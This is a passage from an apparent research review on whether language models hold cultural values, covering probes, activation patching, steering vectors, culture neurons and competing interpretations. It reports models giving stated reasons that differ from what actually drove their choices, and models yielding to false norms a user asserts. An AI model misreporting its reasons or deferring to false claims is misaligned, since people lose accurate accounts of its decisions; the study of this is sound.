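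A linear probe multiplies each number in one of the model's internal states by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights so that the total predicts a label, such as whether the user is Indonesian, and test the probe on prompts they held back. If it succeeds, the information can be read from the state, but the model may never use it. To make sure the probe isn't just detecting the word "Jakarta", researchers should compare it with a predictor given only the words of the prompt.

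Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information it represents. Researchers run the model on two prompts, one from a user in Jakarta and one from a user in Boston, and copy the internal state at one layer from the first run into the second. If the advice changes, the copied state contains something that affects it, though this may not be the information the researchers meant to test. They can also delete information by blocking attention to a phrase or setting chosen neurons (single numbers in a layer) to zero. Deletion needs a control, because damaging any part of a network can make its answers worse.

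A steering vector is a difference between averages, which researchers add to the state while the model writes:

steering vector = average state with a feature − average state without it

new state = old state + α × steering vector

The number α sets how strongly the vector is added. If adding the vector makes the advice more family-minded, then pushing the state in that direction is enough to change the text. This result would not establish whether the model ever moves its own state that way.

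### Choosing a custom and writing it

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study to combine these methods with free text. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 records from 75 countries, based on descriptions of social norms in the Cultural Atlas, an online reference work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro extracted the norms and wrote a situation for each. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present. According to the atlas, a host in Indonesia should put it aside and open it later.

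The researchers could add any combination of three kinds of evidence to a situation: the country, the norm and, for 3,495 records, a sentence about an underlying value. They could also state a norm contradicting the documented one, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B either chose between two actions or wrote advice freely. Two other models judged whether the written advice matched the documented norm and agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time.

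| Evidence in the prompt | Llama, chosen | Llama, written | Gemma, chosen | Gemma, written | Qwen, chosen | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 43.7% | 77.8% | 40.4% | 75.9% | 51.9% |
| Country | 75.6% | 58.2% | 83.7% | 63.2% | 87.3% | 74.5% |
| True norm | 85.6% | 76.0% | 97.8% | 77.4% | 95.3% | 82.4% |
| Country and true norm | 93.4% | 92.6% | 98.1% | 93.1% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
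| Country and contradictory norm | 36.0% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 16.2% | 44.0% | 42.9% |

Models chose the documented behaviour in two-option questions far more often than they recommended it in written advice. Naming the country increased how often the written advice matched that behaviour by 14.5 to 22.8 points, but increased accuracy on the two-option questions by only 5.7 to 11.4 points. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests overstate how well models behave when they write.

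Guessing may explain much of this gap, since random answers to two-option questions are right half the time. If a model can identify the correct answer for a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. With the country named, k is 51% for Llama, 67% for Gemma and 75% for Qwen, compared with 58%, 63% and 75% for written advice. The correction also doubles the gains from naming the country on the two-option questions, to between 11 and 23 points, and only Gemma still gains much more in writing. The correction is rough because models may not guess evenly, but the raw gap is weak evidence that they hold knowledge of norms that is missing from their writing.

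The results point to a default. When prompts gave no evidence of the country, written advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 21.8 to 26.3 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. The researchers read 45 mismatched answers for the other countries, and nearly all recommended a specific alternative, typically the direct, punctual and egalitarian manners of an international office. All the prompts were in English, so the default may differ in other languages.

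Stating a value along with the country raised the match with the norms by 8.4 to 13.0 points. For example, when asked who should represent a company in Sudan, Llama listed language skills and expertise if given only the country. When also told that authority and status matter, it recommended a senior, respected figure. The value sentences were written from the norms, so some may have revealed the answer, but the gain was still 6.6 to 11.1 points when the value sentence and the norm shared no content words.

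### Where the country and the norm show up

Arif and colleagues recorded the models' hidden state just before the reply began, with and without a country named. Naming the United States moved the state less than naming any other country. The shift was 52% of the average for countries outside the English-speaking five in Llama, 54% in Gemma and 73% in Qwen. They take this to mean that a model given no country already behaves as if it were in the United States. The shift could also be small because "United States" is so common in English text that it adds little information anywhere. However, countries whose names moved the state further also gained more in written advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, as expected if the default is near the United States.

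They also averaged the models' states for each country and measured the distances between these averages. For the 43 countries in the World Values Survey, the distances correlated with differences in survey answers at 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. Some of this correlation remained after they removed the effect of geography. Information related to people's values can therefore be read from the models' states, but this does not show that the models favour any of those values.

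When a prompt states a norm that contradicts the documented one, a model "resists" if its written advice still follows the documented norm. A linear probe on the model's internal state before it replied predicted resistance well, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen case of resistance higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. A predictor given only the words of the prompt scored 0.65 to 0.68.

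One result for Qwen shows that a feature can predict a model's behavior without controlling it. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a state as a sum of a few active features. A single feature predicted Qwen's resistance with an AUROC of at least 0.83. Yet switching such a feature off left resistance unchanged at 46.2%, and switching it on raised resistance only to 49.5%, an increase that chance could explain.

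Blocking the stated norm had a much larger effect. When the reply could not attend to this contradictory norm in any layer, resistance rose from 18.0% to 58.0% in Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% in Gemma. Blocking it only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32, or 18 to 23 of Gemma's 48, produced most of this effect. Blocking attention to an equally long phrase in the situation did not noticeably raise resistance. In Llama, eight attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, accounted for almost all of the effect of layers 12 to 15. In Gemma, the effect was spread across more heads. Most of Qwen's layers don't allow this kind of blocking, so the researchers overwrote the norm's internal states instead, which raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%.

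### Knowledge that a claim overrides

Arif and colleagues then looked only at cases where the model had given the right advice from the country alone. When the prompt included a contradictory norm, Llama resisted it in 25.5% of these cases and Gemma in 17.6%. With the norm blocked, the figures rose to 88.9% and 85.7%. The researchers conclude that the models keep their knowledge of the country while they follow the false claim, and that the error comes from how they weigh that knowledge against the claim.

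Part of this result was inevitable. A prompt cannot delete anything from a model's parameters, and blocking the model's access to the norm in a prompt makes that prompt almost the same as one that names only the country. The test used only cases where the country-only prompt gave the right answer, so perfect blocking would have restored nearly all of them. The test shows where the prompt's claim enters the reply, but not that the correct norm was active in the network while the model wrote the wrong advice. Some separate evidence suggests that the country remained represented. In Llama, the distances between countries' representations hardly changed when the prompt added a contradictory norm (correlation 0.96). They changed more in Qwen (0.86) and Gemma (0.66).

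The strongest support for the conclusion about weighing comes from changing how the prompts introduced the claim. On the records used for this test, resistance to the plain claim was 18% in Llama, 15% in Gemma and 48% in Qwen. Attributing the same words to a guide to local customs cut resistance to 5–8% in all three models. When the user added "I am not sure this is right", resistance rose to 43%, 60% and 91%, respectively.

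Following the user's claim about a custom isn't always a mistake, though, since she may describe her own family more accurately than the Cultural Atlas does. Qwen often treated the claimed norm as a condition of the scenario, sometimes while noting that the usual practice was different. If the woman wrote that careers come first in her family, and the model told her to go, the advice would reflect what she had said and reveal little about the model's own priorities.

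Fine-tuning on situations that named only the country improved written advice by 4.5 to 11.8 points but reduced resistance to contradictory norms to 4–15%. When the training examples also included contradictory norms with corrections, resistance rose to 85–92% and was about as high for eight countries left out of the training. The models had apparently learned a way of handling claims that was not tied to particular countries. They also became 5 to 7 points worse at following true norms and less willing to do what a person in the scenario had genuinely asked for.

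The study has an important gap on values because the researchers tested how value sentences affected the models' answers but did not record the internal states for those prompts. Their analysis locates information about countries and stated norms, but none of their interventions targets a value such as family duty.

### Steering Gemma towards Turkey

Steering vectors seem to come closer to values, because they can shift what a model writes without any change to the prompt. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues built one for each of five countries in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025). They began with questions that had an American answer and a local one, such as whether the user's name was more likely to be George or Sergey. Models gave the local answer much more often when an English prompt stated the country than when the prompt was in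 the local language but didn't state the country. This resembles models' failure to apply units of measurement they know.

One experiment used patching in Gemma 2 9B to look for the source of the difference. The model's state from a question in Russian, with options A and B, was copied into a run on the English version, with options 1 and 2. When this was done between roughly layers 23 and 30, the model became more likely to give the number of the local option. A finished answer would have carried over as a letter, so the state evidently contained something like "answer for this culture", which the model then applied to the numbered options.

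The steering vector for Turkey was the model's average state with "I live in Turkey" in the prompt minus its average state without a country. The table shows how often Gemma gave the local answer, averaged over the countries.

| Questions | Local language only | With steering | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| First names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 56% | 61% | 79% |
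| CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge | 75% | 77% | 86% |

The vector worked best on cities and names, and barely improved the results on CulturalBench. These figures may overstate its effect, since they use the layers and strengths that worked best. One of the questions, about where children commonly live after they reach adulthood, is close to the woman's problem, but it asks about common practice rather than what she should do.

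The researchers also averaged the vectors of all countries but one and applied the result to the country left out, which raised its share of local answers too. In the two-option questions, such a vector might represent only "not American". With five options from five countries, it still raised local answers from 29% to 57% for Russia, but only from 23% to 29% for France. Because such a vector makes answers more local in several countries, it seems more likely to control how the model adapts to context than to represent a value.

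Steering made free text more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues sampled stories, recipes and other short texts from Gemma and had GPT-4o compare them for stereotypes. The scores were close to zero without steering or a stated country, 0.09 to 0.27 with steering, and 0.13 to 0.40 with the country stated. They describe steering as reducing stereotypes, which is true only in comparison with stating the country. French was an exception even to that, with 0.27 for steering and 0.19 for stating the country, although the difference is within the margin of error. Repeated texts were more varied with steering than with the country stated.

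Steering sometimes produced text about the wrong country. When asked for a traditional dance, the model steered towards Turkey described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The Bangladeshi vector produced a dance from Tamil Nadu in India, and the Russian vector produced a recipe for Ukrainian borscht. These are single examples, but they suggest that the vectors partly encode a region or a general impression of foreignness. Such a vector might make the advice to the woman sound Indonesian without reflecting what Indonesians think about her problem.

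### Neurons tied to cultures

Looking for individual neurons gives a more detailed picture, and side effects again matter. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, scored each neuron in six open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters:

score = activation × rate at which the probability of the correct answer changes with the activation

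The product estimates how much that probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. The researchers kept the neurons with the highest scores on questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries, and removed those that responded only to country names. Then they set the remaining neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, to zero.

In Gemma 3 12B, setting the neurons identified as cultural to zero cut accuracy on cultural questions about other topics from 64% to 38%, where guessing would give 25%. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero left accuracy at 64%. Scores on general language tests fell much less in most of the models. In the Llama model, however, accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 77% to 52%, so the neurons there were not specifically cultural.

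The neurons were less strongly linked to values than to facts. In one test, the models predicted how people in a given country answered the World Values Survey. Removing the neurons made predictions significantly worse in three of the six models and slightly better in two others. Even this test measures a model's knowledge of other people's values, not its own values.

Yamamoto and colleagues also found neurons tied to single countries. Removing the neurons tied to Mexico damaged answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain second most, so related cultures seem to share neurons. The pattern was less clear for etiquette. Even the most important neuron across cultures helped on only 29% of the questions, which suggests that such neurons hold particular pieces of knowledge rather than control everything the model knows about a culture.

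Where these neurons are depends on the method used to find them. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, identified them by how selectively they activated on texts from different cultures. On average, 57% of these culture neurons were separate from those for language, and most were in the upper layers. Yamamoto and colleagues found theirs in the lower and middle layers. They could not reproduce Namazifard and Galke's result in Gemma 3 12B, where the neurons selected by that method had almost no effect on the model's answers. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that those neurons respond to typical word patterns, which would make them useful for predicting a culture's texts but not for answering questions about it.

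### From "can be steered" to "holds the value"

A vector that steers a model towards a culture must act on something the model already has, since adding a few numbers could hardly teach it what people eat in Bangladesh. But if a vector makes a model write in favour of family duty, that does not show the model already held that value. The same Gemma model could be steered towards Turkey, France, Russia, Bangladesh and the United States. If steerability were enough, it would hold the values of all five at once, and "holding a value" would mean no more than being able to write about it.

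The researchers also choose the vector's direction and strength. They build the vector from prompts that state a country, so adding it may work much like adding the sentence "I live in Turkey" to a prompt. A model's response to that sentence would not prove that it already held Turkish values, so its response to the vector may not prove this either.

A stronger test would start from the model's default. Researchers could look for a direction that separates the model's own career-minded advice from its family-minded advice on jobs, using dilemmas without a country. They would then check two predictions:

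- Removing the direction should make the model's usual advice less one-sided, including on marriages and ageing parents, which played no part in finding it.
- The model should still be able to describe accurately what Indonesian and American families expect.

If both held, the direction would be part of what makes the model favour one side. If removing it also destroyed the descriptions, it would more likely represent knowledge about families. If it worked only for jobs, it would be too narrow to count as a general value. None of these four studies ran such a test. They give good evidence that cultural information can be read from inside the models and that changing it can alter their answers, but very little evidence about which values the models themselves favour.

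### From small open models to the largest ones

The internal experiments by Arif, Veselovsky and Yamamoto and their colleagues all used models with between 8 and 27 billion parameters. Some findings held across models. In all three CultureLens models, for example, the stated norm began to affect the reply a little over a third of the way through the layers. Finer details differed, such as the eight attention heads that had a large effect in Llama but little in Gemma. A map of neurons or heads from one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even one of similar size.

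Model size may also affect the behaviour these experiments try to explain. In the study by Veselovsky and colleagues, the advantage of stating the country shrank from 35 points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in the 27B version, and from 37 in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in the 70B version. In CultureLens, the largest model resisted contradictory norms most often, but it came from a different family than the other two, so size may not be the reason. Its lead disappeared when the false claim came from a guide to local customs.

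For the largest commercial models, usually only the developer can inspect or change activations. Outsiders can repeat the tests that need no internal access, such as attributing a false norm to a guide or having the user doubt it. If a much larger model also accepted a false norm attributed to a guide, that would suggest it handles such claims similarly, but not that it uses the same layers. Models that reason at length before answering are harder to probe because the state just before the reply follows pages of the model's own text. A probe there might only detect a decision the model had already written down.

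## Four interpretations of the evidence

Suppose a model usually tells the woman to take the job, sometimes changes its advice when the question comes in a different format, and gives her parents slightly more weight when she mentions Jakarta. Researchers could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the model values independence. One might say that it does and that the tests are noisy. Another might say that the answers reflect only the tests. A third might say that the model can write as many different people, and a fourth that it has one habit, which it adjusts too little. Each interpretation has some support in the findings and depends on a premise that is open to doubt.

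### A steady profile that tests obscure

1. A model's answers to the same question vary between runs and wordings.
2. Averaged over many questions, the answers settle around a centre, and the centres of different models are close together.
3. The averages would not settle in this way unless something steady in the models produced them.
4. Therefore, models share a stable set of values, and most of the variation is noise from the tests.

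Zhang, Chen and colleagues defend this view most explicitly. They define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" and compare it to a crystal, with individual answers scattered around a rigid core. The utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted and the near-identical profiles on VALACT-15K also support this view.

However, almost any process has a steady average. Each of the 106 models answered 150,000 queries. If single answers were independent and had a standard deviation of one point, an average over that many would have a standard error below 0.003 points, even if the model drew every answer at random from fixed probabilities. A steady average is therefore very weak evidence that a model holds stable values. The important test is whether the average stays the same when the context changes.

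The claim that models share one core is also doubtful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues sorted the survey's human respondents into five types and matched each model to one of them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 matched a type that scores near zero on stimulation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model matched a type that scores very high on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' explanation of the core is also unclear, because they say both that post-training deliberately produced it and that post-training fails to override it.

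A defender of the view that models hold stable values could drop the claim that they share one profile and argue only that each model has its own. She could also accept that single answers are partly random, as in the hypothetical model B, and require only that a model's overall lean persist across changes of wording, language and setting.

### Profiles that exist only in the test

1. If a model had cultural values, they would survive changes of format, and its answers on some issues would predict its answers on others.
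2. Changes of format often move answers further than countries differ, and a few cultural dimensions do not show which countries a model resembles overall.
3. A questionnaire produces a score whether or not there is anything to measure.
4. Therefore, the profiles are products of the tests, and models have responses but no values.

Khan and colleagues come closest to this position, since they supplied most of the evidence for the second premise. But they criticise survey-based methods and don't claim that models lack values. In their psychometrics review, Ye and colleagues leave open whether such tests capture real patterns or "sophisticated statistical mimicry". That phrase does little to distinguish the two possibilities, because models produce all their text by statistical prediction, including any text that expresses a steady pattern.

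Inconsistent results also don't establish that a model has no values, because the test may be unreliable. A bathroom scale may give a different reading each time, but the person standing on it still has a weight. Someone who denies that models have values could reply that we know about weight from better scales, and that nobody has a better test for a model's values.

Other measurements agree to some extent, though. On several questionnaires, models' answers fall near those of rich, mostly Western countries, and their written advice best matches the norms of English-speaking countries when nothing in the prompt indicates a country. A tendency to choose middle answers could distort all the questionnaire results in the same direction, but it could not make a model recommend Australian manners in its own words. If the whole pattern comes from the tests, then the questionnaires and the writing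 tasks must produce similar results in quite different ways.

### Many characters, selected by context

1. In pre-training, a model learns to continue texts by very many people, who have different values.
2. It continues a new text as the kind of writer that the text suggests.
3. Different contexts suggest different writers.
4. Therefore, the values in a reply belong to a character that the context has selected, and the model has no set of its own.

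According to Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, a chatbot's instructions set a scene with a helpful assistant in it, and the model plays that part. In their account, the model keeps open every character that fits the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out, but it never commits to one fully defined character as an actor who has studied a role would.

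They illustrate this with a guessing game. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object and tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object at the start. The chatbot only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones, so if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

For advice, the idea amounts to this equation:

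P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | conversation, character) × P(character | conversation)

The sum runs over all the characters the model could play. Suppose that, given the woman's message, the model plays a career adviser with probability 70% and a family elder with probability 30%. If the adviser would tell her to go 90% of the time and the elder 20% of the time, the model tells her to go 69% of the time. Now suppose she also calls the chatbot "Auntie", which is three times as likely in a conversation with an elder as in one with an adviser. The elder's probability rises to 56%, and the model tells her to go only 51% of the time, even though her problem and the model's parameters are the same.

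Kovač and colleagues call a model a superposition of perspectives. They prefer "perspectives" to "characters" because a computer log or a program written by thousands of people also has a perspective. They reject the idea that a model resembles an individual, mainly because of the shifts they found after unrelated conversations and in different text formats. Shanahan and colleagues go further and say that the underlying system has no beliefs, preferences or goals. On this point they agree with those who think models have no values, although they expect the characters to behave as if they had some.

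One difficulty is that Shanahan and colleagues are mainly concerned with models before post-training, which teaches a model to play one character, the assistant, in nearly every conversation. If that character wrote 95% of a model's replies, its values would for most purposes be the model's values. The theory is also hard to test, because some mixture of characters would fit any set of answers. We could make it testable by requiring each character's values to be consistent with one another. Researchers could then have a model advise on both the job and the marriage in one conversation, and repeat this many times. If the model favours family on the job, it should also favour family on the marriage in the same conversation, even if its advice varies widely between conversations.

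In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for limits to how much context can change the values a model expresses. They wrote 36 scenarios in which two of Schwartz's values conflict, such as a surveillance plan that sets security against self-direction. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, responded to versions of each scenario in three ways, neutrally, as a supporter of one side and as a supporter of the other. GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed a given value. For 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, responses written as the value's supporter scored highest, neutral responses scored in between and responses written as its opponent scored lowest.

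This mostly shows that models follow instructions, just as a student who argues both sides in a debating club doesn't change her values between rounds. But even when prompts invited criticism of self-direction or universalism, all ten models remained neutral or favourable on average. They were slightly unfavourable to power and conformity even when invited to praise them. If context alone selected the values, the models should have criticised self-direction as readily as power. Part of the difference may still come from the arguments available, since people have written far more against the pursuit of power than against tolerance and concern for others.

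### A default that moves only part of the way

1. Without a country cue, a model's advice leans towards the norms of particular countries.
2. Naming another country moves the advice towards that country's norms, but not far enough.
3. The model has relevant knowledge about the country that it has not used.
4. Therefore, the model has one steady tendency, which its cultural knowledge only partly adjusts.

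The findings of Arif and colleagues fit this position best. One suggests that the default can persist even when a prompt states a different custom. When prompts stated a true norm of a country outside the English-speaking five that conflicted with what the model would otherwise have advised, the models followed the norm in only 61% to 67% of cases. The models followed it in 88% to 92% of cases when the prompts also named the country, apparently because the name made an unfamiliar custom credible.

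It is harder to establish that models have cultural knowledge they don't use. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested this with mythology, where names are easier to check than values. They compiled the names of figures in 27 roles, such as the sun god, across ten cultures. A linear probe on the activations of 18 open models identified a name's culture with an average accuracy of 79%. The models picked the right name from ten options 67% of the time, but produced it unaided only 26% of the time. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the differences between cultures but lose them when they write.

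But the probe was given the name and only had to identify its origin. Many people who know that Amaterasu is a Japanese name could not name the Japanese sun goddess. The spelling of the names alone was enough for 60% accuracy. The wrong answers also don't look much like a default, since when a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. A dominant tradition showed up more clearly in the multiple-choice test, where models picked the Greek counterpart in 49% of their errors about Roman figures.

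Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models often misjudge how norms differ is a further problem, because a model can't apply knowledge it lacks. A defender can reasonably reply that models may know enough about some topics, such as opening gifts, and too little about others. But researchers must then show, for each topic, that the model knew enough to make the adjustment it didn't make. They must also allow for the fact that you can tell little about a person from their country alone, so a careful adviser would also adjust only partway.

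### What each interpretation predicts

The table shows what to expect in four cases if each interpretation is true in its simple form.

| Interpretation | Same dilemma reworded | Same dilemma with a country named | A new issue | Activations changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady profile | Same advice, apart from random variation | Little change in the model's own advice | Advice fits its advice on other issues | Weakening a value changes advice on every issue where it matters |
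| Product of the test | Advice changes easily | Erratic change, no closer to the country | No connection with other issues | Effects don't carry over to other tests |
| Many characters | Same advice if the wording suggests the same writer | Large change, towards people there as texts portray them | Advice fits together within a conversation, but not between conversations | Switching the character changes many values together |
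| Default with weak adjustment | Same advice | Change in the right direction, but too small | Advice leans towards the same norms | Strengthening cultural information moves the advice further from the default |

Paraphrasing a dilemma doesn't separate the interpretations well, because three of them predict the same result. Comparing different kinds of change helps. Trhlik and colleagues found that paraphrasing significantly changed far fewer choices than moving the question into an essay or a Reddit post. This fits the idea of many characters, since a Reddit post suggests a different writer and a paraphrase doesn't. However, reversing the order of the options also changed answers, even though it doesn't suggest a particular writer. So for closed questions, some of what looks like a profile comes from the test.

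Naming a country produces the clearest result. Written advice in CultureLens moved towards the documented norms but stopped short of them, as the weak-adjustment view predicts. The weak correlations in Kharchenko and colleagues' advice test are also compatible with that view, although for some values the advice did not move in the right direction. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' success in steering values with assigned roles seems to conflict with it, but a role such as civil-rights activist makes clear which value to defend, whereas playing an Indonesian requires knowing what Indonesians value. Models may therefore be able to take on almost any role and still portray many people inaccurately.

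There is little good evidence about new issues. CultureLens covers topics as varied as gifts, feedback and business meetings, so the English-speaking default it reports is fairly general, but most of its norms concern manners. On VALACT-15K, models' profiles differed between types of dilemma.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared a standard questionnaire with their conflict scenarios and found a stranger inconsistency. In the scenarios, tradition became more important in all ten models, by an average of 0.78 points on a six-point scale, while conformity became less important in nine, with an average change of −0.99. The two values are neighbours in Schwartz's circle, and the scenarios set both against the same three opposing values, so they should have moved in the same direction if the models had coherent value profiles. But each value had only nine scenarios, so the details of the stories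 may explain the difference.

The activation experiments confirm that models can hold information about a country without acting on it. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that steering a model along one cultural dimension consistently shifted it along another. The paper interprets this as a sign that the network stores the values in a connected form. Connected values would fit either a coherent profile, in which changing one value changes others, or a switch to a different character. An imprecise steering vector could also cause the second shift. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether the values that moved together are also correlated in people. These experiments didn't test the weak-adjustment view's prediction about the default itself, because none of them isolated the default and removed it.

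### How consistent people are

Kovač and colleagues reject comparing a language model to an individual, partly because people's values are stable over much of their lives. But psychologists spent decades arguing about how consistent people are. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that people's behaviour in one situation poorly predicted their behaviour in another, with correlations rarely above about 0.3. Some readers concluded that the people who measured personality traits had largely invented them, and some people now suspect the same of models' values.

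One answer to Mischel was that psychologists had been looking at too few situations. If r is the correlation between behaviour in two single situations, and k is the number of situations in each of two averages, the correlation between the averages is:

correlation = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2 and k = 25, this gives 0.86. People can therefore differ reliably in their average honesty, even though one honest act only weakly predicts the next. Similarly, a model could lean steadily towards independence over thousands of dilemmas even if its advice on the job barely predicted its advice on the marriage. The average would matter to someone studying the model's influence on a whole country, but it is of little help to the woman, who asks only once.

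Mischel himself later developed another answer with Yuichi Shoda, arguing that a person's consistency often takes the form of if–then patterns. One child may regularly become aggressive when other children tease him but not when an adult warns him, while another child does the opposite. Averaging over situations hides this stable difference. A model whose advice always changed in the same way when the language changed would have such a pattern.

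Bicultural people are a close parallel. In *Multicultural Minds*, Hong, Morris and colleagues (2000) showed students in Hong Kong either Chinese or American cultural symbols, then a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group. Those who had seen Chinese symbols were more likely to explain the fish's behaviour by the influence of the others. Hong and colleagues call this cultural frame switching. On their account, a person can know two cultures well, and a cue brings one of them to mind. The experiment used pictures as cues and tested explanations of behaviour rather than values, but multilingual people's answers to values questionnaires shift in a similar way.

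This justifies only some of the changes seen in models. A cue that points to a culture is a reason to think in that culture's terms, but reordering the answer options or writing the question in C++ is not.

The VALACT-15K study found that people's declared values don't always match the actions they choose either. A similar gap in a model therefore doesn't by itself show that the model lacks values, unless most people lack them too.

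A fair test would compare single answers from models with single answers from people, and averages with averages. It would allow a model's answers to change in response to relevant cues, as long as they changed in the same way each time. But this test would only help decide whether a model has values in the sense that people do. Someone choosing a model to advise millions of users could reasonably demand more consistency than any human adviser shows.

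### Values that a model does not state

When asked directly, a model might say that career and family matter equally and that only the woman can decide. If it still advised most people in her position to leave, it would be unclear whether its direct answer or its advice reflected its values.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats attitudes as bundles of dispositions, so what a person says about an attitude is only one part of having it. In one of his examples, a professor sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but her spontaneous reactions to her students are biased. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be misleading to say simply that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. On this view, the model would be a similar in-between case, with some of the dispositions that go with valuing independence but not the disposition to say that it values independence.

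Schwitzgebel's earlier accounts include dispositions to have conscious experiences, which a model may not have. His more recent position, superficialism, emphasises stable patterns in outward behaviour and related dispositions rather than what a system is made of. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models meet a limited version of this standard.

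They had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one theme, the options were drugs whose efficacy, safety, adherence and durability were each low, medium or high. The other themes were policies and software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. From the models' choices on 400 problems per theme, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each attribute carried:

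log-odds of choosing A = constant + Σ weight × (level in A − level in B)

Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety, 0.4 for adherence and 0.6 for durability, and the constant is zero. Drug A is one level better on everything except safety, where it is two levels worse. The log-odds are 1.5 − 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.5, so the model should choose A about 62% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice. If the model chose A and cited durability, its stated reason would differ from the calculated one.

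On 100 new problems per theme, the weights predicted 80.4% of the choices. A rule that weighted all four attributes equally did clearly worse, so the models prioritized some attributes over others. The attribute the models named matched the calculated one only 61.0% of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named it.

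The 61% match is less impressive because a sensible model wouldn't name an attribute on which its chosen option was worse. If the three levels were equally common, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would match the calculated one roughly 50% to 60% of the time. The named attributes may therefore reveal little about the weights beyond what the choice itself reveals.

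A further test suggests that the calculated reasons explained the models' choices better than the stated ones. In 314 cases where the two reasons differed, Freedman and Toni removed one of the two attributes from the problem. Removing the calculated one changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. These cases came from only three combinations of model and theme, but they show how a researcher could find a priority that is missing from a model's stated reasons.

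Freedman and Toni claim only a weak form of belief, confined to one kind of decision, because they estimated the weights separately for each theme. Their results therefore don't show whether a model that gives safety a high weight for drugs also does so for policies. They could check this with their existing data, because safety is an attribute in both themes. For cultural values, researchers could use a set of job offers that vary in pay, how interesting the work is and how much the parents need help, then test whether the resulting weights predict the model's advice about marriages. If the weights did, the priority would count as a value, or something close to one, on a dispositional account, whatever answer the model gave when asked about it.

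### Which interpretations can be true together

A model can have both a steady profile and a weakly adjusted default, because the profile may be the default, as it is in invented model A. People who describe a steady profile are usually interested in what stays the same across wordings and issues, while those who describe a default are usually interested in what fails to change when a country is named.

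A model that can play many characters could still have a default one, if post-training has made the assistant by far the most likely. This would explain why tuned models are more stable than base models, and why the characters that Mixtral played became more alike as conversations went on. The many-characters interpretation would be wrong if a model's values stayed the same whichever character it played.

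The view that tests create the profiles conflicts with the other interpretations only if it applies to every test. The exchange rate between American and Japanese lives may depend on the lack of a neutral option, for example, while the lean in written advice may not come from the test. Researchers therefore have to judge how much the test contributed to each result.

The mistakes a model makes when playing other people could help show whether it has a value of its own or only a favourite character. Suppose it writes letters of advice as an aunt in Jakarta, an aunt in Boston and an aunt in Lagos, and researchers compare them with letters from real aunts. If the model had its own lean towards independence that affected every role, all three fictional aunts would be more independent-minded than the real ones. If it were only drawing on how texts portray such people, its errors would follow stereotypes,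 and the Jakarta aunt might well be more devoted to family than real aunts there.
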